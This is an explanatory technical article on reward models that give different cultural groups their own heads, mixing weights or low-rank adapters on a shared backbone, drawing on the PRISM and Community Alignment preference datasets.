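# Reward models with culture-specific adapters and heads on a shared backbone

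## What is a reward model, and why would cultures need different ones?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns one number. The higher the number, the more likely people are to prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because qualities such as tact or clarity have no formula, but almost anyone can tell which of two answers is better. Comparing answers is often easier and more reliable than giving each one a mark, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model replaces the annotators and scores far more answers than they could read.

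The scores therefore depend on who the annotators were. People make preference labels under particular instructions, under time pressure and in a cultural context, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and two reasonable people may disagree. If people in one country tend to prefer an answer that people in another reject, a single score per answer cannot suit both. Several research teams have responded by sharing one large network across groups of people and adding a small part for each group. In most of the data, a group is the annotators who live in the same country.

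### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, a preference probability $p$ corresponds to a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

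Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself and can't be compared with a 4 from another reward model. This becomes a practical problem when several groups have their own scores and someone wants to combine them.

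Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where $y_i^+$ is the answer that the annotator preferred in pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ the one that lost. This is ordinary logistic regression on score gaps. Each pair pulls on the network with a weight of one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no weight, a pair with nearly equal scores has a weight of about one half, and a pair that the model ranks firmly the wrong way round has a weight close to one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the effect as an implicit search for hard examples. Where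 two groups disagree about a pair, though, the pair stays hard for good: the labels keep pulling in opposite directions until the pulls cancel.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several weaknesses of the formula: it can't represent ties, it requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it reduces safety, helpfulness and everything else to one number. Long answers also tend to get higher scores than they deserve.

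### Backbone and head

To build the network, developers usually take a language model that someone has already trained on a large body of text, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put a much smaller layer in its place. The large part that remains is the backbone. It reads the prompt and the answer and produces a vector of features, $h(x,y)$, usually from the last token of the text. The small new layer is the reward head, a list of weights $w$ with one weight per feature:

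$$r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y).$$

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, added a linear head to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained the model on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. One pass through the data worked better than longer training. Other reward models use backbones as small as 350 million parameters, but larger backbones usually generalize better to new data.

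The head needs only a few thousand numbers, far fewer than the backbone. The backbone determines which differences between answers can affect the score, and the head determines how much each difference counts. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) accordingly calls the feature vector of a trained reward model a "preference representation".

### How the score is used

In reinforcement learning, a language model called the policy answers a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. Over many rounds, an algorithm such as PPO or REINFORCE adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N selection draws N answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and shows the user the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

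Both procedures amplify majority preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, a best-of-two system that draws both will show A every time, because it uses only the order of the scores and not the size of the gap. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, though developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. A reward model that ranks a pair against a group's wishes therefore disadvantages that group more than the label percentages suggest.

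### What pooling does to a smaller group

Suppose that two groups label the same pair of answers to the same prompt. The larger group supplies 90% of the labels and prefers A with probability 0.8. The smaller group supplies 10% and prefers A with probability 0.2. A pooled model, trained on all the labels together with no group-specific part, sees A win with probability

$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2=0.74.$$

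When a share $p$ of the labels favours A, the average loss at a score gap $\Delta$ is $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta)=p$. The pooled model learns a gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, about $+1.05$. Models trained separately on each group would learn a gap of $\ln 4$, about $+1.39$, for the larger group and $-1.39$ for the smaller group.

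The pooled model ranks the two answers correctly for the larger group, though the gap between their scores is somewhat too small. For the smaller group, it ranks them backwards. The usual summary statistic mostly hides this error. That statistic is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Using a separate score for each group would raise overall accuracy from 74% to 80%, but the smaller group's accuracy would rise from 20% to 80%.

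Collecting more labels of the same kind does not change the result, because the proportions stay the same. Giving both groups equal weight does not fix a single score either, because the pooled preference becomes exactly 0.5, the score gap becomes zero, and the model ranks neither A nor B higher. Pooling also does not always follow the majority, because strength of preference counts too. If the larger group preferred A only 55% of the time and the smaller group preferred B 99% of the time, A would win 49.6% of the labels, and the pooled model would put B very slightly ahead.

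A trained network may well treat the smaller group worse than the example's arithmetic does. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs on which annotators split with pairs on which they largely agreed, and found that reward models predicted similar score gaps for both, even when trained on every annotator's label. If the same happened in the example, the predicted gap would be closer to that of a pair with consensus than to the moderate $+1.05$. The example could also overstate the harm, because it assumes that the prompt reveals nothing about the group. A prompt in Hindi carries some information about who is asking, and a pooled model can use it.

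### The two main datasets

How often real groups disagree in this way has to be measured, and most of the later results rely on two collections of human preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded people talking with 21 language models and rating the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a large survey in five countries and then released a dataset called Community Alignment. The often-quoted figure of 15,000 people is for the survey, while a separate set of 3,603 annotators produced the dataset.

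| | PRISM | Survey by Zhang and colleagues | Community Alignment dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India (3,000 each) | US 672, France 505, Italy 531, Brazil 703, India 1,192 |
| Recruitment | Prolific, a crowdwork site | YouGov, a polling firm | a commercial data-labelling vendor |
| Languages | English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | the same five; 66% of comparisons not in English |
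| Task | rate up to four answers to one's own prompt | choose among four fixed answers to each of 20 prompts | choose among four answers at each turn of a conversation |
| Comparisons per person (median) | 19 | 20 shown to each | 67 |

PRISM participants each held about six conversations, with two on anything they liked, two on something that touched their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four different models replied to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation. Researchers can turn these ratings into preference pairs by comparing the scores of two replies. Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples in the US and the UK, and set up 33 country-specific studies so that other world regions would carry similar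 weight. The sample still skews White, Western and educated.

Participants' region affected which models they liked. Relative to its overall rank among the 21 models, Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the US. Some of this may be noise, because even random samples of 100 people spread their favour fairly evenly over the top ten models. Disagreement within a single country was at least as clear. In the US sample, the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared.

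The survey by Zhang and colleagues is the better test of differences between countries, because everyone chose from the same answers in translation (in India, half of the participants read them in Hindi and half in English). The 60 prompts covered everyday requests such as travel tips or help with a wedding toast. Each came with a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and three further answers, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one in between. For most prompts, the dimension was either traditional against secular-rational values or survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew these two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

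Those dimensions separate countries well in the original poll, but here the distributions looked much alike in all five countries, while people within each country varied widely. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, rarely bring up the topics the World Values Survey asks about, such as God, abortion and national pride. The countries did differ in how often people picked the default answer: 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Translation or a preference for a certain style could explain that spread as easily as a difference in values.

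The same team found that when a language model writes four answers independently, as is usual for the answers shown to annotators, the four tend to express the same values. On average, only 15% of such sets contained even one answer expressing traditional values. Prompting a model to write all four together, with the instruction that they represent diverse values, raised this to 60%, and most of the answers in Community Alignment come from this method. To test how the answers affect training, the team trained language models (policies, not reward models) towards each set of values, with a GPT-4o judge in place of human annotators. With direct preference optimisation, a common training method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on PRISM's answers beat the original model on traditional values 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. Training on the more varied answers raised this to 81%.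 Reward models should be affected too, because annotators' choices between two answers that express the same values can't reveal that groups hold different ones. A small gain from culture-specific parts on PRISM may therefore be due to the similarity of the answers as much as to the people rating them.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

Both datasets sort people mainly by country, which is a rough stand-in for culture. In Community Alignment, about 64% of the Indian annotators identified as Indo-Aryan and 26% as Dravidian, and they worked in two languages. The vendor gave all annotators instructions in English and screened them for some proficiency in it, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Zhang and colleagues built subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity (2,215 people in all), but they could not balance education and warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.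 So a score "for India" describes a fairly educated, English-reading set of Indian annotators. It also combines groups within India, so the smaller groups again have less influence on it.

### One model, many models, or something between

A developer who accepts that groups differ has three broad options. The cheapest is a single pooled model, which uses every label but misranks answers for smaller groups wherever they disagree with the rest.

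Training a full reward model for each group removes that conflict, but each model then learns only from its own group's labels. PRISM has about 18 rated turns per person, so a country with 50 participants would contribute about 900, which is very few for fitting a network with billions of parameters. Each model would also use most of its labels to relearn what nearly everyone agrees on, such as that an answer should address the question. With a 72-billion-parameter backbone, separate models for five countries would require storing 360 billion parameters.

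The remaining option is to share one backbone across all groups and give each group a small part of its own. That part may be a separate reward head, a set of weights for mixing a few shared scoring directions, a low-rank adapter (a compact trainable correction to the backbone's weights), or a small expert model used alongside the main one. The shared part can be trained on everyone's labels, so each group's few labels are needed only to learn how that group differs. If two groups respond to the same features of an answer but weigh them differently, a new head with a few thousand parameters is enough. If one group cares about something that the shared features barely represent, such as a form of address that is polite in one place and cold in another, reweighting those features won't capture it, and the backbone itself has to change.

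## How do separate heads on a shared backbone work?

The cheapest way to give each group a part of its own is to leave the backbone untouched and replace only the last layer. A developer takes a trained reward model, removes its reward head and freezes the rest, so that further training can't change the backbone's weights. Every answer then has one fixed feature vector, $e(x,y)$, whichever group is judging it. Group $c$ gets its own list of weights $v_c$, and its score is

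$$r_c(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top v_c.$$

To fit the weights, the developer subtracts the losing answer's feature vector from the winning answer's to get a difference $\Delta$. The score gap is $\Delta^\top v_c$, and fitting a head is the usual Bradley–Terry logistic regression, run once per group on that group's labels. With a small penalty on large weights, the problem has a single best solution, so the result doesn't depend on where training starts.

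Because the features never change, the backbone has to process each training answer only once. The developer can store the resulting vectors and add another group by fitting one more regression. In use, one pass through the backbone serves all groups, and computing each group's score takes only a few thousand more multiplications.

### What a head can and cannot express

A head sets how much each feature counts, and in which direction. Suppose there are just two features, directness and formality (real features rarely have such clean names). Answer A is 2 higher than answer B in directness and 1 lower in formality, so $\Delta=(2,-1)$. For a group with the head $(1,\ 0.6)$, the score gap is $2-0.6=1.4$ in favour of A. For a group with the head $(-0.2,\ 1)$, it is $-0.4-1=-1.4$, in favour of B. These are almost exactly the gaps the two groups needed in the pooling example, where no single score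 could produce both. The heads still agree where the groups do. If one answer is 1 higher in directness and 2 higher in formality than another, the gaps are 2.2 and 1.8, so both heads favour it.

A head can't add a feature that the backbone doesn't compute. If two answers have the same feature vector, $\Delta$ is zero, and every group's predicted preference is 50%. Very small feature differences are almost as limiting. Suppose two Hindi answers differ only in whether they address the reader with the polite *aap* or the familiar *tum*. If this changes the features by only 0.01 along some direction, a head needs a weight of 100 on that direction to produce a score gap of 1, and the penalty on large weights will usually prevent that.

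A linear head can't make the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, some people may like familiar address in a chat about football but dislike it in a letter to a tax office. A linear head can capture this preference only if the backbone already has a feature for the combination of address and situation.

Most of the designs below start from an existing reward model, whose backbone was trained on pooled labels. This strengthened features that helped predict the pool's choices, and may have weakened ones that matter only to a small group. A developer can test for this by collecting pairs that differ in only one respect, fitting a head on some of them and scoring the rest. If accuracy stays near 50% even with many pairs, a head can't use that feature, so giving the group its own head won't help.

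### LoRe: a few shared directions, mixed by each user

Separate heads learn nothing from one another, so each has to relearn whatever the groups have in common. The alternative is a reward basis, a small number of scoring directions that all groups share and that each group mixes with its own weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that most later work builds on. The name stands for low-rank reward modelling and is easy to confuse with LoRA, the low-rank adapter.

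The idea comes from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each film and a rating in each cell. Most cells are empty, but if tastes vary in only a few basic ways, every row is a mixture of a few typical rows, and a handful of ratings is enough to estimate the mixture. A reward model can't use such a table directly, because it would need a column for every possible pair of prompt and answer. Bose and colleagues therefore replaced the columns with a function of the features. Let $A$ be a matrix with $K$ rows, each of them a scoring direction as long as the feature vector. The product $A\,e(x,y)$ is a list of $K$ basic scores for the answer, and user $u$ mixes them with weights $w_u$:

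$$r_u(x,y)=w_u^\top A\,e(x,y),\qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}=1.$$

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one.

The method has two stages. In the first, the developer gathers preference pairs from a set of known users and fits the shared directions and all the users' weights together, by minimising

$$\sum_{u}\frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{\Delta\in D_u}\log\!\big(1+e^{-w_u^\top A\Delta}\big),$$

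where $D_u$ is the set of difference vectors from user $u$'s pairs. The factor $1/|D_u|$ gives every user the same total influence on the shared directions, however many pairs each one labelled. Bose and colleagues chose $K$ by validation, from values between 2 and 50.

In the second stage, a newcomer arrives with a few labelled pairs. The developer freezes $A$ and minimises the same loss over the newcomer's $K$ weights alone. Suppose $K=2$, and answer A has basic scores of 2 and 0 while answer B has 0 and 1. A newcomer with weight $t$ on the first direction and $1-t$ on the second gives A a total of $2t$ and B a total of $1-t$, so A scores higher when $t$ is above one third. At $t=0.5$ the predicted probability of choosing A is 62%, and at $t=0.1$ it is 33%. If the newcomer chooses B, the estimate of $t$ falls, which changes the predictions for every other pair. The developer therefore learns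 much more from one label than with a head of several thousand free weights, provided that the newcomer's taste is a mixture of the shared directions.

Bose and colleagues describe three ways to build the basis:

- A linear layer on frozen features, as above. The basis can only re-weight what the backbone computes. All their experiments used this option, with features 4,096 numbers wide from an existing reward model.
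- A small neural network on the same frozen features. It can combine features, and so could handle the case of familiar address in a letter to a tax office, but it can't recover a distinction that the feature vector has lost.
- Low-rank adapters in the backbone's earlier layers, trained along with the basis. These can change the features themselves. All users share the adapters, so only the mixing weights remain personal.

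Fitting a product of two unknowns is harder than fitting separate heads, because the loss is no longer convex and the result depends on the starting point. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured this effect in a closely related model. Changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 0.03, while changing the penalty settings moved it by about 0.001. A developer who compares two settings from different starting points may therefore mistake the effect of the starting point for the effect of the settings. The same team found that the accuracies in the original LoRe paper depended on a formatting error in the data, so for now they can't be used as evidence for the method.

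### PAL: users as points in a space of answers

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, started from an older idea in psychology, Clyde Coombs's ideal point model. Each person has a point somewhere in the space of possible answers, and of two answers the person prefers the closer one. A small network $f$ rearranges the backbone's features so that ordinary distance matches people's judgements, and the score is the negative squared distance to the user's point $a_u$:

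$$r_u(x,y)=-\lVert f(e(x,y))-f(a_u)\rVert^2,\qquad a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,p_k.$$

The $p_k$ are $K$ prototype points that all users share. As in LoRe, each user's weights are non-negative and add up to one, so each user's point is a weighted average of the prototypes. For a new user, the developer keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights.

Distance can represent a preference for a particular amount of a quality. If a user's ideal formality is 6 and three answers have formality 2, 5 and 9, the squared distances are 16, 1 and 9, so the answer at 5 ranks first. A linear head on formality alone always ranks that answer second, because more formality either always raises the score or always lowers it.

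The two models are closer than they look. Multiplying out the square gives

$$-\lVert f(e)\rVert^2+2f(e)^\top f(a_u)-\lVert f(a_u)\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when answers are compared. Only the middle term differs between users, and it is a linear head with weights $2f(a_u)$ on the rearranged features. The preference for a right amount comes from the first term, which is the same for every user.

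Chen and colleagues also built Model B, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the model can represent a user who wants brief recipes but detailed medical answers. It scores an answer by taking the inner product of the answer's features with a mixture of $K$ prompt-dependent directions. Bose and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their formula in which the basis is a small network.

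PAL worked well when the researchers built disagreement into the data. One dataset used statements that fit different invented personalities, and each simulated user had one interest, such as art or mathematics. Given enough comparisons per user, accuracy rose towards 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of personalities. In another test, the researchers added colour filters to generated images and gave two groups of simulated users opposite colour tastes. At the strongest setting, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, against 75.4% for a model with a single shared preference.

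On real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the prototypes barely improved accuracy. Accuracy for known users was 59.3% with one prototype (equivalent to a pooled model), 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the project that collected the summaries gave annotators a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. That is plausible, since such a procedure removes the disagreement that PAL represents, but these results don't rule out that the method misses real differences. In their simulations, several prototypes did worse than one when there were too few samples per user.

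### Why the sign of the weights matters

LoRe and PAL both forbid negative weights. Suppose LoRe has only one shared direction $v$, and two groups have opposite tastes along it. For any pair, the first group's score gap is $w_1\,\Delta^\top v$ and the second group's is $w_2\,\Delta^\top v$. Since neither weight can be negative, the two gaps never have opposite signs, so the model can't rank any pair in opposite orders for the two groups. LoRe's weights must also add up to one, so both weights equal 1 here and the model is the same as a pooled model.

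If weights may be negative, setting $w_2=-1$ reverses the second group's ranking. Otherwise, the developer can add a second direction, $-v$. A group with weights $(t,\,1-t)$ then has a gap of $(2t-1)\,\Delta^\top v$, which has the same sign as $\Delta^\top v$ for $t$ above one half and the opposite sign below it.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on simulated people. They defined 60 personas as mixtures of likes and dislikes over ten concepts, most of them stylistic, and had every persona judge the same pool of 1,200 answers. At least two personas disagreed about which answer was better on 37% of the distinct pairs. With one shared direction, LoRe's non-negative weights gave an accuracy of 0.51, about chance, while signed weights gave 0.89. With two directions, LoRe also reached 0.89, and the two 0.89 results differed by less than the variation between runs.

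The test confirms the algebra, but under favorable conditions. A single signed direction reached 0.89 only because most of the planted disagreement ran along one line, and real groups are unlikely to have exactly opposite preferences. The personas' tastes were also built as linear functions of the backbone's own features, so the experiment can't show whether frozen features contain what real cultures disagree about.

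Non-negative weights are less restrictive than the example suggests. They confine each group to the region between the shared directions, which is a line segment for two directions and a triangle for three. A large enough triangle can enclose any finite set of points in a plane, so three directions with non-negative weights can represent the same groups as two with signed weights. In general, $K+1$ non-negative directions can replace $K$ signed ones. With features 4,096 wide, the extra direction adds 4,096 parameters. This works only if the directions are free to spread out. The released LoRe code includes an optional penalty that pulls the basis towards the original reward head, and a strong penalty would make opposite tastes harder to represent. Eldagla and colleagues switched it off for their comparison.

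If a model has a single direction with signed weights, a negative weight reverses every ranking for that group, including those on which everyone agrees. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one signed direction to real users from Community Alignment, this happened in 13 of 1,000 user fits. A model with more directions can avoid this by using one for shared preferences and another for disputed ones, so that only the weight on the disputed one has to change sign.

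The other drawback is that the individual directions can't be interpreted on their own. Multiplying the basis by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every score unchanged, so the data can't determine which set of directions is correct. A large weight on "direction 3" for India and a small one for France therefore reveals nothing about either country, because an equally good fit could reverse the pattern. Requiring non-negative weights rules out some of these alternatives but not all, just as different triangles can enclose the same points. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only quantities that are the same for every equivalent basis, such as the full direction obtained by combining the basis directions with a user's weights. Comparisons between cultures should use these full directions or the predicted preferences on a common set of answers.

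### When the unit is a culture instead of a person

Bose and colleagues designed their method for individual users, as did Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues mention that people who share a demographic or socio-cultural background may have similar tastes, but neither team grouped its users by country. The formulas still apply if $u$ stands for a country, but the reasons for choosing one design over another change.

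A country has far more labels than a person does. If each of the 505 French annotators in Community Alignment made the median of 67 comparisons, France would contribute about 34,000, which is plenty for a head with 4,096 weights. In PRISM, a country with 50 participants has about 900 turns, which make only 2,700 pairs even at three pairs per turn. When a head has more weights than its group has pairs, some setting of the weights will almost always rank every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. The basis is useful for countries of that size because 2,700 pairs are ample for fitting eight mixing weights.

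There are also far fewer countries than people. A basis compresses a thousand users into a few directions, but five countries need at most five directions. If each country has all its weight on its own direction, the basis is a set of separate heads. Separate heads for $N$ groups need $4{,}096\,N$ numbers, and a basis of $K$ directions with weights needs $4{,}096\,K+KN$. For five countries, the basis is therefore smaller only if it has four or fewer directions.

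| Design (features 4,096 wide) | Shared parameters | Per group | Total for 20 groups | Total for 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear heads | 0 | 4,096 | 81,920 | 20,480 |
| Basis of 8 directions, as in LoRe | 32,768 | 8 | 32,928 | 32,808 |
| 8 prototypes and a small network, as in PAL | 2,392,064 | 8 | 2,392,224 | 2,392,104 |

For 20 groups, the basis needs 40% as many parameters as separate heads. For the five countries of Community Alignment, it needs more. The PAL row uses the network size from Bose and colleagues' comparison, but Chen and colleagues used only 594,000 parameters in their summary experiment. These differences don't matter for storage, since the 81,920 parameters in 20 separate heads are only about 0.001% of a backbone with 8 billion. The important difference is that 4,096 numbers must be estimated from each group's labels with separate heads, compared with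 8 with a basis.

Finally, people within a country have different preferences, so a national head repeats the pooling problem at a smaller scale. Giving each annotator personal weights on the basis, in addition to the country's weights, partly solves this. PAL starts an unknown user with the average of all known users' weights. A cultural version could start with the average for the user's country instead, then adjust the weights as that person's labels come in.

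### What other multi-head reward models show

Developers have put several heads on one backbone for purposes unrelated to culture, and their experience is a fair guide to the design's trade-offs. Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025), in *MOSLIM*, gave one reward model separate heads for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each head sorts an answer into levels instead of giving it a score. With coarse levels, the model put 92% of answers in the right class with a 7-billion-parameter backbone and 97% with a 72-billion-parameter one. With five levels each for helpfulness and honesty, accuracy at picking the level fell to 29% and 38%. Zhang, Jiang and Yang report that their method used much less GPU time than the methods they compared it with, though some of that saving probably comes from training one policy instead of several.

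MOSLIM's heads also have an easier task than cultural heads would, because they score three different qualities of a response, and one response can be both helpful and honest. Heads for India and Brazil would score the same quality, and would have to score a response in opposite ways whenever the two groups disagree.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, give a cleaner measure of how much time and space a shared backbone saves. To find out how far a reward model's scores depend on chance in training, they first trained a full reward model with one head on about 50,000 preference pairs, using Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google. They then froze the backbone, added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data. Each head has 2,048 weights, so this stage had only 20,480 trainable parameters. It took 7 hours on four GPUs,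 against 51 hours for the first stage. Part of the difference comes from a shorter run (2,060 training steps against 4,125), but each step was also about 3.6 times faster. Ten full models would have taken up about 90 gigabytes, while the shared version needs just over 9.

Storing the features in advance can further reduce the compute needed for training. Chen and colleagues finished a typical PAL experiment, which uses a small network on top of a frozen model's features, within two hours on a single consumer graphics card.

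The ten heads learned from identical labels but still gave the same answer quite different scores. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance across heads for the preferred answer had a median between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the test set. Much of this is harmless, because heads can differ by a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. *RewardUQ* (2026), which describes groups of small heads on a language model's features as a common way to estimate uncertainty, warns that such constants can inflate the apparent disagreement. But Banerjee and colleagues found that the heads also disagreed about the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which these constants don't affect. The median variance of the gap was 1.4 on chat prompts, a standard deviation of about 1.2, and close to zero on reasoning prompts. Heads fitted to two countries could therefore differ by that much on chat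 prompts without any cultural difference between the countries.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a reward model whose heads share one base model to save computing resources, and in which each training example goes to a randomly chosen head. A cultural model differs mainly in that it sends each example to the head for the annotator's country. A developer can therefore use random assignment as a control by training the same model twice, once with the real countries and once with annotators shuffled into made-up groups of the same sizes. If the national heads predict held-out choices no better than the made-up ones, the country labels have not improved the predictions, even if the national heads give different scores.

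## How do per-culture low-rank adapters work, and what can they share?

When a group's preferences depend on a feature that no head can use, the backbone's output has to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes the output by training a small correction to some of the backbone's weights while keeping the original weights frozen.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying vectors by large matrices. Take one such matrix $W$, with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

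$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 8 or 64. *CuMA* (2026), which goes on to mix several adapters with routing weights, writes the output for an input vector $h$ as $Wh + B(Ah)$. The matrix $A$ reduces $h$ to $r$ numbers, each of which measures one direction in the input, and $B$ turns those numbers into a correction to the output. Developers usually set $B$ to zero at the start, so that the adapted model begins with exactly the backbone's scores.

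Adapters often go into the attention matrices, which govern how much a model draws on each part of a text when it processes another part. The reward model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) has an adapter in every attention matrix and a linear scoring vector on top. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) trains adapters and a reward head to score images, using pairs in which one image is culturally preferred. To produce a separate score for each country, a developer can keep one backbone and store an $A$, a $B$ and a head per country.

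### Why an adapter can reach what a head can't

Recall the two Hindi answers that differ only in whether they use the polite *aap* or the familiar *tum*. Suppose that in some middle layer the two answers differ by 1 along a direction for form of address, and that the layer's matrix shrinks this direction to a hundredth of its size:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta h=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\Delta h=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

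If later layers don't enlarge the difference, a head again needs a weight of 100 for a score gap of 1. A rank-1 adapter with $A=(0\;\;1)$ and $B=(0\;\;1)^\top$ adds 1 to the lower right entry of $W$, so the difference after the layer becomes 1.01 and a head weight of about 1 is enough. If the entry had been 0 instead of 0.01, and no other path through the network carried the information, no head could have recovered it, but the adapter still could because it acts before the information disappears.

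Later layers also process the strengthened signal and can combine it with signals about the situation to produce a feature for familiar address in a letter to a tax office.

The drawback is that each culture has its own features, so a developer can't store one set and fit every culture's head to it. Training runs each answer through the network on every pass, and scoring one answer for 20 cultures means running the layers above the first adapter 20 times.

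Adapters also have far more parameters than heads. At rank 8, an adapter for one $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix has $8\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)=65{,}536$ parameters. That is 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the matrix, but 16 times the size of a linear head. A network with 32 layers and two adapted matrices in each would need about 4.2 million parameters per culture. A PRISM country with 50 participants has about 2,700 pairs, so an adapter of that size can easily fit the quirks of those few people.

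### Sharing one factor

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, reduce the number of parameters by giving all users the same $B$. User $i$'s correction to the weights is

$$\Delta\Theta_i = B\,W_i,$$

where $W_i$ is the user's own factor and takes the place of $A$ in the formula above. The shared $B$ fixes the $k$ directions in which any user's correction can change the layer's output ($k$ is the rank). Each $W_i$ determines which inputs set off those changes, and how strongly. If the users are countries, France and India could both use a direction that raises the score of formal answers, while different wording triggers it in each.

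Putting all the users' corrections side by side gives one wide matrix, $[\Delta\Theta_1,\dots,\Delta\Theta_N]=B\,[W_1,\dots,W_N]$, whose rank is at most $k$. LoRe's reward basis uses the same idea in the last layer, but with far fewer parameters per user. A LoRe user with eight directions has 8 parameters of their own, while $W_i$ at rank 8 has 32,768 for every adapted matrix.

| Design, for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Shared parameters | Per culture | Total for 20 cultures | Total for 5 cultures |
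|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the matrix | 0 | 16,777,216 | 335,544,320 | 83,886,080 |
| Separate adapters, rank 8 | 0 | 65,536 | 1,310,720 | 327,680 |
| Adapters with one shared factor, rank 8 | 32,768 | 32,768 | 688,128 | 196,608 |

When the adapted matrix is square, sharing one factor across cultures saves less than half of the adapter parameters, however many cultures there are. The saving is 40% for five cultures and 48% for 20.

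Liu and colleagues prove that fewer parameters also mean that each user needs fewer labels. Their main theorem bounds how much expected reward user $i$ loses when a policy relies on the estimated reward model. For $N$ users with $N_p$ pairs each and a matrix of size $d_1\times d_2$, the loss is at most a constant times the square root of

$$\frac{k(d_1+Nd_2)\,\ell}{N N_p\,\nu}+\frac{k d_2+\log(N/\delta)}{N_p}+\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail}}}{N}}+b_i .$$

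Here $\ell$ is a logarithmic factor, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The two fractions with $N_p$ in the denominator shrink as people label more pairs. In their numerators, the $k d_1$ parameters of $B$ are divided among all $N$ users, while each user's own factor adds its full $k d_2$. For 20 cultures at rank 8, that gives about 34,400 parameters per culture, compared with 65,536 for separate adapters.

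More labels do not reduce $\Sigma_{\text{tail}}$, which measures how much of all the users' true corrections lies outside the best $k$ shared directions, or $b_i$, which measures the same for user $i$ alone. A culture that differs from the others in an unusual way has a large $b_i$, and more labels from that culture won't remove this error unless the developer also raises the rank. But raising the rank too far weakens the guarantee, because $\nu$ reflects how much the users' corrections use the weakest of the $k$ directions. If they hardly use it, $\nu$ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

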